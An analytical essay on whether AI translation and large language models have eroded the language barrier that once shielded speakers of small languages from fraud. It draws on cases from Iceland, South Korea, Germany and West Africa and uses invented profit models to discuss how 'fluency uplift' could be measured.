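# Has AI Removed the Language Barrier to Fraud? The Evidence and How to Measure It

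## The language barrier to fraud and the meaning of AI uplift

Business email compromise (BEC) is a fraud in which someone poses as a manager or supplier by email and asks a firm to make a payment. For example, a fraudster might pose as the manager of a sports club and ask the treasurer for a quick transfer just before the banks close. A fraudster who writes English can send this email unchanged to a club in Ireland. An Icelandic treasurer could probably read it too, but it would look odd, because an Icelandic manager would write in Icelandic, a language with only about 400,000 speakers. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the treasurer of the Icelandic football club Afturelding received an email of this kind, and police attributed the credible Icelandic in such messages to free translation apps.

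The language barrier to fraud is the reach or success that a fraudster loses by not knowing the victim's language well. It has given speakers of less common languages some protection. In Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch*, Rachel Tobac, who runs the security firm SocialProof Security, described an Icelandic client that had never before worried about employees falling for scam emails but now did. Machine translation has weakened the barrier for years, and large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write, translate and converse, have weakened it further. How much fraud this has added is a separate and harder question, because fraudsters already had ways around the barrier.

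### How much language each fraud needs

Phishing needs the least skill in the victim's language. A phishing message poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank or a parcel carrier, to obtain passwords, card details or payments, and it can consist of one line and a link. Fraudsters can get one good translation and send a million copies of it. They can also buy a phishing kit, which is ready-made software for sending the messages and running the fake site behind the link, and these kits often include translated templates.

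BEC usually takes a short exchange, since the treasurer may write back with a question. It can also involve speech. The Journal reported in March 2026 that fraudsters who target small Irish firms increasingly follow the email with a phone call or text message to make the request seem more urgent and believable. A fraudster with a perfect written translation but no spoken English would be unable to make that call.

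Romance baiting takes far more writing, because the fraudster builds an online relationship over weeks or months before steering the victim into a fake investment. Much of this work is done in scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where many people work on online fraud, some of them trafficked. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, nearly all of it by text. Stock translations are not enough for this work, because each reply has to fit what the victim has just written.

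In voice phishing, the caller poses as the police, a bank or another authority. The caller must understand speech on a poor line and answer within a second or two, and the victim hears the caller's accent from the first word.

Frauds that need conversation are costly. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists reported losses for 2025 of $3 billion to BEC, $929 million to confidence and romance fraud, and $798 million to government impersonation. Reported losses to investment fraud were $8.6 billion. Romance baiting ends in a fake investment, so its losses could be counted under either romance or investment fraud.

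### The parts of the barrier

A fraudster needs three skills to overcome the language barrier. Writing a correct message is the easiest for software to supply. Conversing is harder because it requires understanding replies and keeping up one persona across hundreds of them. The third skill is sounding native, which requires the right degree of formality, the right idioms and, on the phone, the right accent. How native a message has to sound varies. The Icelandic detective Dadi Gunnarsson told Insurance Journal that the scam emails had the awkward capitalisation and syntax typical of Google Translate but still fooled many people.

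The victim's languages matter too. Kristjan Asgeirsson, an Icelandic fishing entrepreneur, lost $68,000 to someone who had broken into his inbox and posed as a trusted American business associate. An American associate can write in English without arousing suspicion. Where people read English well, a foreign fraudster can already pose as a foreign supplier or admirer. The language barrier only stops the fraudster from posing as a local, such as a club manager, a police officer or a clerk at the tax office.

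Local roles also require knowledge that translation doesn't provide. The sender of a fake-manager email has to know who the manager is and who can release money, and it helps to know when the banks close. One group of fraudsters in Iceland copied the website of a respected business newspaper down to its pink background. *Fraudulent Instructions*, a page on the Icelandic government's website, Island.is, warns that fraudsters pick moments of uncertainty, such as holidays or the arrival of new staff. AI may well help fraudsters gather this kind of knowledge. Mike Britton of the email-security company Abnormal AI told Axios that scammers can use chatbots to compile dossiers on companies' sales teams within minutes. But this is help with research, which benefits native speakers just as much, so it should be counted separately from help with language.

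### From phrase tables to live speech

Google began working on translation about twenty years ago, when most systems were phrase-based. They cut a sentence into short runs of words, looked up each run in a table built from texts that existed in both languages, and chose the combination that seemed most probable in the target language. This worked tolerably for languages with simple grammar and plenty of translated text. Icelandic has little translated text, and its nouns and adjectives change form with case, number and gender, so a table built from those texts lacks most of the forms. Google Translate added Icelandic in 2009, and in those early years translation software could render the Icelandic word for "youth" as "Youtube".

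Neural translation replaced the tables from about 2016. A neural network takes in the whole sentence and produces the translation word by word, so an ending late in the sentence can agree with a noun near its start. Experts cited by Insurance Journal say the apps became good enough at Icelandic around 2018. Fraudsters have widely used such tools. BetaNews' *Automated translation services help deliver BEC attacks* describes two groups that posed as executives in at least 13 languages, including Danish and Estonian. The security company Abnormal Security named the groups Midnight Hedgehog and Mandarin Capybara.

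LLMs reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022. Older apps could already translate sentences, but an LLM can also follow instructions about tone and role, and it can read a whole conversation and draft the next reply. Gressel and colleagues report that workers in scam compounds use LLMs in both ways, and that some paste in the output of other translation software and ask for a rewrite in a style such as upper-class professional. For a short email, an LLM improves on neural translation mostly by adding polish. The gain is larger over weeks of chat because the model takes over part of the conversing as well as the writing.

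Speech translation came last. Earlier systems typically chained several programs, and delays of four to five seconds were common. Google Research's *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* describes a single model that cuts the delay to two seconds and keeps the speaker's voice. Google Meet's speech translation had handled five languages, always to or from English, before Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announced a model for more than 70 in mid-2026, which runs a few seconds behind the speaker and preserves intonation and pitch. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* lists Icelandic, Estonian, Finnish and Japanese among the supported languages.

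These systems still have audible flaws. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), warns that the voice may shift after a long pause and that the model can struggle to identify a language spoken with a non-native accent. The translation company DeepL launched a rival for more than 40 languages in April 2026. The Next Web's *DeepL launches real-time voice-to-voice translation in 40+ languages* reported that it lagged by one to two sentences and spoke in a fixed synthetic voice. On November 26 DeepL released a successor and said it had halved the median delay, but it gave no absolute figures, according to EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%*. A delay is a bigger problem for a fraudster impersonating the local police than for colleagues in a meeting. Fraud statistics for 2025 predate these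 products, so they can show little about live translation of calls into small languages.

### Fluency uplift and the counterfactual

Fluency uplift is the extra fraud that occurs because AI supplies language skill, compared with what would have occurred without it. In symbols,

U = F(with AI) − F(without AI),

where F is some measure of fraud over a given period. Only the first term is ever observable. The second is the counterfactual, what fraudsters would have done without the AI, and it is rarely "nothing". They might have used older translation software or hired speakers. They might also have stayed with victims whose language they knew.

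Suppose a gang uses an LLM to write to Icelandic firms and defrauds ten of them in a year. It would have defrauded seven with the translation software of 2022. The gang used AI in all ten frauds, but the fluency uplift is three.

The word "uplift" comes from AI safety research, where it means an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word because it presumes an increase, and prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. The objection is fair, since fluency uplift could be zero for some kinds of fraud. The same paper asks researchers to name the comparator, which may be unaided work or work with an older tool. For fraud, the answer depends heavily on that choice. Machines have done a great deal to open Iceland to written fraud if the comparator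 is a world without translation software, but if it is the software of 2022, LLMs can have removed only what was left of the barrier by then, which was probably little for a three-line email and a lot for a phone call.

Much writing on AI and fraud leaves out the comparison with fraud committed without AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging AI models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. It applies this test to a 2023 study of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person, and faults the study for not examining its assumptions, including those about whether such messages were already cheap to produce without AI.

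Evidence that fraudsters use AI therefore does not establish uplift. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 reported using ChatGPT daily in their operations, with translation among its routine tasks. This is strong evidence of use, at least in their compounds. But the compounds were large and profitable before they had ChatGPT, and insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than automated access to the models. The interviews do not show what the compounds would have earned with the same workers and older software.

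Counts of "AI fraud" have the same gap and a second one. PPC Land explains that IC3 tags a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentions AI. By that count, AI was involved in about $30 million of the 2025 BEC losses, roughly 1%. A treasurer who receives a well-written email cannot tell whether AI wrote it, so the tag misses most such use. The tag also includes frauds that would have succeeded without AI. The actual uplift could therefore be higher or lower than 1%.

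Some researchers do use a baseline. The UK's AI Security Institute ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 LLMs, with scenarios that included romance scams and the impersonation of chief executives. One of its two measures was whether a model gathered relevant information better than basic web search. But the institute scored only the models' answers, and whether better answers lead to more victims remains an open question. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind and acknowledges that systematic evidence on how AI might facilitate these crimes is lacking.

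Timing alone cannot show that better translation caused a rise in fraud. Iceland's wave of online fraud in 2018 and 2019 began when translation into Icelandic had just become good, but the government had also lifted its limits on sending money abroad only months earlier. Either change could have drawn fraudsters in, and separating their effects requires comparing Iceland with places that went through only one of them.

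### Attempts, victims, money and where the victims live

A claim that AI has increased fraud can refer to four different outcomes: the number of attempts, the number of victims, the money lost, or the distribution of victims across countries. These don't necessarily change together. Cheap translation could multiply attempts while spam filters stop nearly all of them, and better translation could deceive more people with the same number of messages.

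The first three can differ widely, as Irish figures show. BPFI's *Almost €19 million lost by SMEs to email‑related scams*, a March 2026 release from the Irish banking federation, reports a survey in which 67% of small and medium-sized firms said that a scam had targeted them within twelve months. Losses to email-related scams came to almost €19 million over two years, at an average of more than €22,000. If the total and the average cover the same cases, fewer than 900 firms lost money. Scams therefore look common if one counts attempts but fairly rare, though expensive, if one counts victims. Trends can also differ from one measure to another. The value of fraudulent payments in Ireland rose by 27% in 2025, to €179 million, while their number barely grew, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

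Distribution is the outcome that the language barrier affects most directly, and the one most easily mistaken for growth. An executive of the email-security vendor Proofpoint wrote in Khaleej Times that BEC attempts in the United Arab Emirates had risen by 29% while reports of email fraud fell worldwide, and suggested AI's command of Arabic as one possible reason. Even if that reason is right, the figure covers only attempts in one country, and most of the email fraud that Proofpoint tracks is still in English. Part of such a rise may be displacement, in which fraud shifts from one country, language or method to another without a rise in the total. The gang with ten Icelandic victims, three of them due to the LLM, may have found the time for those three by dropping three Danish firms it would otherwise have defrauded, which would leave the total for the two countries unchanged.

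## How language shapes the profits of fraud

A gang with good Icelandic will use it only if Icelandic victims bring in more money than they cost. Language affects both income and costs at several stages of a fraud. The size of these effects determines whether AI makes a country newly profitable for fraudsters or only makes existing fraud slightly cheaper.

### Offender, target and guardian

The criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979. It holds that a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to come together in the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone or anything that could have prevented the crime. A burglar has to be at the house, but place matters much less online, and Yar (2005) asked whether the theory still works there. In fraud by message, a shared language partly replaces a shared place in bringing the offender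 and target together.

Language affects all three elements. It limits the number of offenders, because someone who wants to defraud Icelanders but can't write to them poses little threat. It also affects how suitable a target is. Criminologists usually break suitability down into value, visibility and accessibility, and a fraudster who can't read Icelandic will struggle both to find out who runs a football club and to write to its treasurer. Finally, clumsy language is a kind of guardian, because it alerts the treasurer that something is wrong. Better translation removes this warning, and the people who lose it may have few other defences because they have seen so little fraud.

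Surveys give routine activity theory mixed support. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* tested it on 9,161 people and six cybercrimes. Visibility clearly mattered, the effects of accessibility and people's own precautions varied, and the value of the target had almost no effect. *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization* (Huber, Pospisil and colleagues, 2025), which used a representative Austrian survey, found that people with more protection were victims more often, perhaps because some took precautions only after a fraud.

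We can learn little about language from these results, because nearly everyone in a national survey shares one. The finding on value is also less damaging than it looks, because a fraudster who sends the same message to a whole country can't see which recipients have savings but can easily see which countries are rich. Some protection also applies to a population more than to a person. *Guardians upon High* (Williams, 2016) studied online identity theft in Europe and measured guardianship for countries as well as for individuals. A rare language could be treated as a form of guardianship at the country level.

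### The profit from one language

Routine activity theory lists what has to be in place for a fraud to happen, but it doesn't give the point at which fraud starts to pay. A simple formula for the profit from one campaign in one language does:

Profit = N × r × s × T − N × c − N × r × h − F

N is the number of people contacted, r is the share who reply, s is the share of repliers who pay, and T is the average take from each payer. The cost per contact is c, the cost of handling one reply is h, and the fixed cost of acquiring the language, through hired speakers or software, is F.

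Some costs rise more than others as a campaign grows. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets raises its cost very little. F is perfectly scalable within a language, since a good translation costs the same for a thousand recipients as for a million. Handling replies by hand isn't scalable, because twice as many replies take twice as much work.

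The following figures are invented. A gang contacts 200,000 people at €0.01 each. Of these, 0.5% reply, each reply costs €10 to handle, and 1% of those who reply pay €3,000 each. To work in the language, the gang could hire speakers for €40,000 or use software for €2,000. The second column shows the same fraud in a language that lets the gang contact a hundred times as many people.

| | 200,000 contacts | 20 million contacts |
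| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 1,000 |
| Takings | €30,000 | €3,000,000 |
| Contact costs | €2,000 | €200,000 |
| Cost of handling replies | €10,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Left before the fixed cost | €18,000 | €1,800,000 |
| Profit with hired speakers | −€22,000 | €1,760,000 |
| Profit with software | €16,000 | €1,798,000 |

In the small language, software turns a loss into a profit, so the gang enters a market it would otherwise have avoided. The gang would have entered the large-language market anyway, and the software raises its profit there by about 2%. By making fluency cheap, software should therefore open small-language markets to fraud, while mainly cutting costs in large ones.

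Each contact in this example earns €0.09 before the fixed cost. A gang that pays €40,000 to hire speakers needs about 444,000 contacts to break even, more than the number of people who speak Icelandic. If it instead spends €2,000 on software, it needs about 22,000.

The speakers of the small language also have to be rich enough for the fraud to be profitable. With these reply rates and costs, entry can pay only if the average take exceeds €1,200. If the average take were €500, the gang would lose money on every contact, however low F was.

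The example may overstate AI's importance, because its only alternative to good software is hired speakers. Suppose the gang already had free translation software whose clumsy output halved the reply rate. It would get 500 replies and five payers, and €8,000 would be left. The gang could already make a profit without the LLM, which would double that profit. If the clumsy language instead put people off after they had replied, halving the share who pay, only €3,000 would be left, because the gang would still have to handle all 1,000 replies. Poor language costs a fraudster more late in a conversation than early on, which is one reason to expect LLMs to matter most for frauds with long conversations.

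*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation with partly measured inputs. It puts the fixed cost of building an AI phishing tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time, and the running cost at about five cents per email plus a minute of work. With a payoff of $136 per successful phish, the tool would need far fewer targets to break even than Iceland has people: 2,832 if 7.9% of clicks led to money, 9,878 if 2.35% did, and 45,860 if 0.6% did.

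But the conversion rates come from legitimate online marketing, because no credible figures exist for fraud, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. The paper says this is likely to make phishing look more profitable than it is. Its headline result, that AI raises the profits of large campaigns by up to 50 times, reflects saved labour rather than fluency uplift, because the tool was compared with human experts who took 30 minutes per email. A fraudster who writes only in their native language would benefit too.

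### Why a more convincing message can lose money

In the invented example, 990 of the 1,000 people who reply never pay, and handling their replies costs €9,900. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2012) argued that these people are the fraudster's central problem. Herley wanted to explain why emails about stolen African millions keep using such a familiar story. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country, although a fraudster could easily claim to be from somewhere else, such as Portugal.

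Herley's answer is that the story acts as a filter. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, so the fraudster wants replies only from people who will go on to pay. Herley calls these people viable. If they make up a share d of the population, the expected return is

R = N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C),

where G is the net gain from a viable person and C the cost of a wasted correspondence. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people whom the fraudster ends up corresponding with. The false positive rate, fp, is the same share among everyone else.

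When d is tiny, nearly everyone is in the group that costs the fraudster money, so a small increase in fp can wipe out the profit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people in a million are viable, that each one who replies yields €3,000, and that each wasted correspondence costs €10. A plausible email that draws replies from all 100 and from 5% of the rest brings in €300,000, but the roughly 50,000 wasted correspondences cost €500,000. An absurd email that draws replies from only 40 of the viable people and 0.1% of the rest brings in €120,000 and costs about €10,000. The plausible email loses about €200,000, while the absurd one makes about €110,000 from fewer than half as many victims.

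The same reasoning limits what a fraudster gains from better prose. In the earlier example, an additional reply is worth having only if its chance of leading to a payment is above 1 in 300, the €10 handling cost divided by the €3,000 take. Suppose a better-written message brings in another 1,000 replies, mostly from warier people, and two of them pay. The gang has defrauded two more people but is €4,000 worse off, because it takes in €6,000 more and spends €10,000 more.

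Fraudsters have a harder time learning whom to pursue in a language with few speakers. Herley points out that they can learn to recognise viable targets only by finding many of them, and that a very accurate method might take hundreds of examples. A campaign in which only ten people pay provides too few. Experience from other countries may help somewhat, but it is unclear how well it carries over.

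Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had data on which emails fraudsters send but not on which ones succeed. The crude emails may come mostly from beginners who can't produce anything better and rarely make money, while a few polished ones earn most of the profit. If so, fluent software would help the beginners a great deal. Both this explanation and Herley's fit the emails he counted, and only data on payments could show which is right.

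Herley's filter is the far-fetched story, and he credits the senders with mastery of a language that isn't native to most of them. People also often misapply his argument to bad grammar, as if fraudsters misspelled words on purpose. A fraudster with an LLM can keep the filter by telling an absurd story in perfect Finnish. The argument therefore limits how much fraudsters can gain from better prose, but it doesn't imply that better prose would reduce their profits.

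Some frauds also don't need this filter. A phishing website can handle a thousand visitors about as easily as ten. In BEC, replies are few and the sums are large, so the sender wants every treasurer to believe the email. Better language should pay off almost fully in both kinds of fraud. The filter matters most in romance baiting and in advance-fee fraud, where the victim pays a fee for a promised fortune or delivery that never comes.

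### When software answers the replies

Herley's filter is worth using only while corresponding with potential victims takes a lot of labour. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that LLMs would reduce that labour. Persuading people had always been the labour-intensive part, they wrote, but one person with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, "in every language under the sun". Fraudsters could then use subtler stories, which work on far more people. The essay was a forecast and offered no data on costs.

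*Game of Phones* (2026) estimates that an LLM can keep a phone scammer talking for $0.10 to $0.30 per conversation. That is the cost to a defender who plays the victim, but a fraudster's side of the call should cost roughly the same. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had LLMs play both seller and buyer in 1,200 chats about a delivery-fee scam and spent at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per simulated payment. The chats were short and the simulated buyers all wanted the item, so each real payment would cost a fraudster more to obtain. Even so, the cost could be many times higher and still be below €10.

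If handling a reply costs €0.30 in the invented example, replies are worth having even when only 1 in 10,000 repliers pays. The better-written message that lost the gang €4,000 now earns it €5,700. The minimum take falls from €1,200 to €230, so fraud could become profitable in languages whose speakers have much less money. Only part of this gain is fluency uplift, because automated replies save a gang just as much work in its own language.

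*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile scam messages posted on Reddit, found that scams asking for a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. One would expect such a rise if replies had become cheaper to handle, and the study notes that it coincided with the spread of ChatGPT. But the study can't show whether software or people wrote the answers, and scam compounds could have produced the same rise by adding workers.

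The compounds still screen targets heavily. Workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues had to find out a target's job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue, and dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. Screening has moved from the opening message to the chat, which suggests that staff time is still scarce. The researchers received no reports of LLMs running the whole trust-building stage on their own, and insiders considered trafficked workers cheaper than LLMs.

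Even if conversation were free, fraudsters would still need to screen the people who reply, because some may be decoys. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between automated fraudsters and automated decoys that pose as victims. To get paid, a fraudster must reveal an account number, and a decoy that gets this far can report the account. If 1 in 1,000 repliers is such a decoy and a lost account costs €500 to replace, decoys add €0.50 to the average cost of a reply, which is more than the conversation itself costs. In the simulations, fraud became unprofitable once decoys passed a certain share of the population, which depended on the assumed costs.

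### Limits that translation doesn't remove

Money mules are people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on, often without knowing where it came from. Banks can reverse many transfers once they discover a fraud, so fraudsters need mules to turn the money into a form that can't be recovered. According to Herley's 2016 paper, a mule lasts for only one or two transfers, and recruiting mules is the bottleneck in bank password theft. At that rate, a gang would need 500 to 1,000 mules to collect from the 1,000 payers in the large campaign. A gang that is already short of mules gains little from a new language. Its fraud in that language may only replace fraud it would have committed in another country. The need for mules limits fraud less where victims pay in cryptocurrency or by instant transfers that banks rarely refund.

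Payment limits reduce how much a fraudster can steal. If a bank or government caps transfers at €1,000, the hypothetical fraud with hand-written replies loses money in every language, however good the translation. Iceland's former limits on sending money abroad may have protected its people this way.

Local knowledge adds to the fixed cost. If a gang has to spend €20,000 learning how Icelandic clubs and banks work, its total entry cost with software is €22,000, more than the €18,000 the campaign leaves to cover it. AI may also reduce the cost of local knowledge, but that saving isn't fluency uplift.

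Police seem to limit fraud less. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of people who run romance-baiting scams are ever caught, and a fraudster in another country can probably almost ignore the risk of arrest. Police can still raise fraudsters' costs by freezing accounts or raiding compounds.

Competition may matter more in the long run. Software that lets one gang write in a language with few speakers lets every other gang do the same, and people grow wary as they receive more fraudulent messages. Heiding and colleagues likewise warn that the large profits they calculate may last only until people adapt. Fraud in a language could therefore surge when gangs first become able to use it, then fade.

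### Predictions that data could refute

If this account is roughly right, fraud data should show the patterns below. Testing for them requires separating the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same years, but for each pattern, some possible result would count against it.

1. Once software becomes good at a small, rich language, fraud in that language should grow faster than fraud in English. Equal growth would point to a cause that all countries share, such as faster payments.
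2. The growth should begin when software became good at the language in question, which for written Icelandic was around 2018. If fraud by short email took off only after ChatGPT appeared, older translation software mattered less than the formula implies.
3. LLMs should have added more to frauds with long conversations than to phishing messages with one line and a link. Similar growth in both would suggest that conversational skill wasn't what held fraudsters back.
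4. Where most people read English well, frauds in which the sender poses as a local should grow faster than frauds in which the sender poses as a foreigner. If both grow equally, the language barrier was probably not the reason.
5. Gangs should gain more from AI in languages they don't speak than in their own. If the gains are equal, AI is saving them labour and the fluency uplift is close to zero.
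6. If replies have become cheap to handle, opening messages should become less outlandish, a smaller share of repliers should pay, and fraud should spread to poorer languages. Opening messages that stay absurd in fluent prose would suggest that screening still pays.
7. If mules or payment limits are the tightest constraint, attempts in newly opened languages should rise much more than losses, or losses there should rise while losses elsewhere fall. If losses rise in the new languages and fall nowhere else, these constraints are looser than Herley's account of mules suggests.

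## How fraud groups found speakers before AI

Fraud groups paid for fluent speakers long before they had LLMs. Some found them among minorities and migrants who knew the victims' language. Others advertised in the victims' country for callers and paid their airfare. This affects how much fraud can be attributed to AI, because a group that can cheaply hire a native speaker gains little from software that does the same job.

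### South Koreans phoned from China

Few foreigners learn Korean, but northeastern China has a large ethnic Korean minority, centred on the prefecture of Yanbian. By most accounts, the early voice phishing gangs in China recruited their callers from this minority. South Koreans recognise the Yanbian accent. Lee, Cho and Jeong (2016), in *Identification of Voice Features for Recently Voice Fishing by Voice Analysis*, write that early calls were easy to spot because the callers spoke a clumsy regional dialect and told stories that didn't fit conditions in South Korea.

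A caller's accent didn't always protect the person who answered. Cho's *Voice Phishing Scam, Prosecution's 'Jjin Center' Blocks It* describes a call from a supposed prosecutor whose pronunciation was slightly awkward. The person who took the call suspected fraud but was still uneasy enough to go to the bank and check for unknown accounts.

By 2009, some gangs were using callers who sounded like native speakers. In Kim's *Voice Phishing Getting Sophisticated* (2009), a 57-year-old businessman called Rhee Jin-shik says he transferred his savings after calls from people posing as the post office, a policeman and a financial regulator. Rhee had heard of voice phishing and expected a Korean-Chinese accent, but these callers sounded like people from Seoul, "just like my next-door neighbors". In 2021 South Korea's financial regulator released 17 more recordings of fraudsters. Park's *Financial Supervisory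 Service Revamps 'Voice Phishing Guardian'* describes the new voices as soft, female and speaking standard Seoul Korean, unlike the clumsy male Yanbian voice that the public knew. The regulator chose recordings that would make good publicity, so they show that such callers existed but not how common they were.

The Seoul accents came from South Koreans who joined the gangs, as Lee and colleagues also report. *Voice phishing fraud and its modus operandi* (Choi, Lee and Chun, 2017) reconstructs the steps of the crime from 182 case files and interviews with 20 detectives, and lists recruiting telemarketers as one of the preparations. Kwak's *Phishing for puppets* reports that gangs lure young South Koreans with advertisements for well-paid temporary work, and that some of them end up in call centres abroad. It describes ethnic Korean Chinese as now mostly collecting cash in South Korea, where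 an accent matters less.

A caller could also leave and start a competing operation. The Asia Business Daily's *MZ Generation at the Center of Voice Phishing* describes a South Korean who couldn't find work at home and took a job at a voice phishing call centre in China in 2019. Prosecutors say he learned the methods over four years, then opened his own call centre and took about 4.4 billion won (over $3 million) from 101 people.

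Gangs later used the same method in Southeast Asia. In July 2025 prosecutors in Seoul described a group in Cambodia whose foreign boss paid for the office, the equipment and the workers' flights. Financial News' *Corporate Voice Phishing in Cambodia Using 'Ma Dong-seok's Name* (2025) reports that all 18 people arrested were Korean, most in their twenties and thirties, and that recruiters had offered them a bonus for each successful fraud. According to So Jin-young's *스캠단지 공동 검거 사례 FBI 등과 공유* (2026), the head of a South Korean police team in Cambodia called the high pay and free flights an investment by the gang.

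These cases leave little doubt that a gang led by foreigners could find native Korean speakers, but they are weaker evidence of how many gangs did so. Investigators made the 18 arrests inside South Korea, while the boss and many members stayed abroad, so it isn't surprising that everyone they caught was Korean. Reports of other police cases don't identify who spoke to the victims. Yoo, in *Voice Phishing Gang Caught Extorting 12.3 Billion Won Using 'Low-Interest Loan' Bait*, covers a call centre in the Chinese city of Qingdao that defrauded 565 people, but 32 of the 40 people police arrested had supplied phones.

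Losses grew as callers' Korean improved, and LLMs had no part in this growth. Lee and colleagues report losses of 59.5 billion won in 2012, 97.4 billion in 2014, and 78.4 billion in the first seven months of 2015. Better Korean may have contributed, but they also blame leaked personal data, which let callers open with facts about the victim.

### German from Turkey, and English for German speakers

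German pensioners have received calls from fake police officers for years. The caller warns that burglars are about to strike and offers to send a colleague to take cash and jewellery into safekeeping. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office told DW that the callers spoke perfect German but sat in Turkey, and that software made their number look like 110, the police emergency line (*'Fake police' stealing from Germany's elderly*, 2019). The ring described in the article took at least €780,000 from 63 pensioners. In *Bundesweite Tagung „Falsche Polizeibeamte am Telefon“ in Frankfurt am Main* (2017), the German detectives' association BDK put nationwide losses in the tens of millions of euros a year, with most victims losing between €15,000 and €80,000.

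After decades of migration between Turkey and Germany, many people in Turkey have grown up or worked in Germany, and fraud groups probably found their German speakers among them. Daily Sabah (2020) reported warrants for 36 suspects over calls from Istanbul. Five of the suspects were German nationals, and the alleged leader owned a company in Germany. Citizenship doesn't reliably show who speaks German, though, since a Turkish citizen may have gone to school in Cologne. None of these reports gives figures on how the callers learned German.

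Migration also gave the gangs people inside Germany. Someone had to go to the pensioner's door, collect the valuables and get them to Turkey. In December 2020, police raided a call centre in Izmir and 48 other locations and found €1.7 million in cash and five kilograms of gold (Associated Press, 2020). A group with perfect German but no couriers couldn't have run this fraud, so the Turkish cases can't show how much language contributed by itself.

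The evidence on Poland is weaker. German investigators have long associated Polish call centres with the "grandchild trick", in which the caller poses as a relative in urgent need of money. In a question to the government, members of the Bundestag named Poland and Turkey as examples of countries with call centres that target people in Germany. The question shows where politicians thought the calls came from, but it doesn't identify the callers.

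Other groups used no German. *Öffentliche Sicherheit*, the magazine of Austria's interior ministry, describes the method in *Anrufkriminalität* (2022). A computer dialled Austrian numbers, played a message in English and asked the listener to press a key. This screened out suspicious people and people who knew no English before a human caller spent any time on them. Those who pressed the key reached an English speaker who claimed to work for Interpol. If they asked why the officer spoke English, the scammer replied that the case was international and Europol was listening in.

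This is Herley's filter applied to language. The fraudsters gave up on everyone who didn't speak English, including many of the pensioners whom the callers in Turkey targeted, and chose a role in which English sounded natural. Similar calls in the name of Europol took millions of euros from people in Germany, according to IamExpat's *Warnings issued after Europol phone scam cons Germans out of millions*. These groups could therefore operate in Germany without speaking German, though they reached only part of the population.

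### English and French in West Africa, English in India

Romance fraudsters usually claim to live near their intended victims, so the locations in their profiles give some idea of whom they target. *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (Suarez-Tangil, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) compared about 3,500 fraudulent profiles from a dating site with 14,720 ordinary ones. Nearly three-quarters of the fraudulent profiles that gave a location listed the United States, followed by the United Kingdom and Germany. Very few listed Spain or Latin America, although the site had many real users there. The paper suggests a language barrier may be the reason. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on romance fraud, cites a study that found the same three countries in the same order, with 63%, 11% and 3% of profiles.

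Wealth, rather than language, might explain where the fraudulent profiles claimed to be. In LSE's *Online romance fraud*, a criminologist who studies Nigerian fraudsters says they often target wealthy Westerners and care little who the money belongs to. That could explain why few profiles claimed to be in Latin America, but it is a weaker explanation for Spain, which is much richer. Germany is evidence against the language explanation, since it ranks third but isn't an English-speaking country. Fraudsters may have found Germans worth pursuing in English, or some of the profiles may have belonged to invented American soldiers stationed there, as a quarter of the male profiles claimed a military job. The data also includes only profiles that the site's moderators caught. If the moderators recognised fraudsters partly by their English, fraudsters who wrote good Spanish could be missing.

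*Strategic business movements* uses interviews with police in Nigeria and Ghana to describe Nigerian romance fraudsters who moved to Ghana. The two countries share an official language, English, but not a border. The coastal road between them runs through Benin and Togo, where the official language is French. A common language would explain why fraudsters went past Benin and Togo to settle in Ghana. But the study looked only at Ghana, so it doesn't show how many settled along the way. English may also have attracted fraudsters more because it made Ghana easier to live in than because it helped them commit fraud.

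Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana's western neighbour, has its own romance fraudsters, known as *brouteurs*, or grazers. They work in French, and their best-known victims live in France, Belgium and Quebec. Young people in the two countries are about equally poor and could target the same rich countries, so comparing the two countries' fraudsters by where their victims live would separate language from wealth better than most of the cases here. If Ivorian fraudsters mainly defraud the French and Ghanaian ones mainly defraud Americans and Britons, the victims' wealth can't be the whole explanation. But what is known about the *brouteurs* comes mostly from individual cases and fieldwork, which don't show how many victims live in each country. Even good counts wouldn't separate language from the other links between former colonies and colonisers, such as relatives abroad and familiar ways of sending money.

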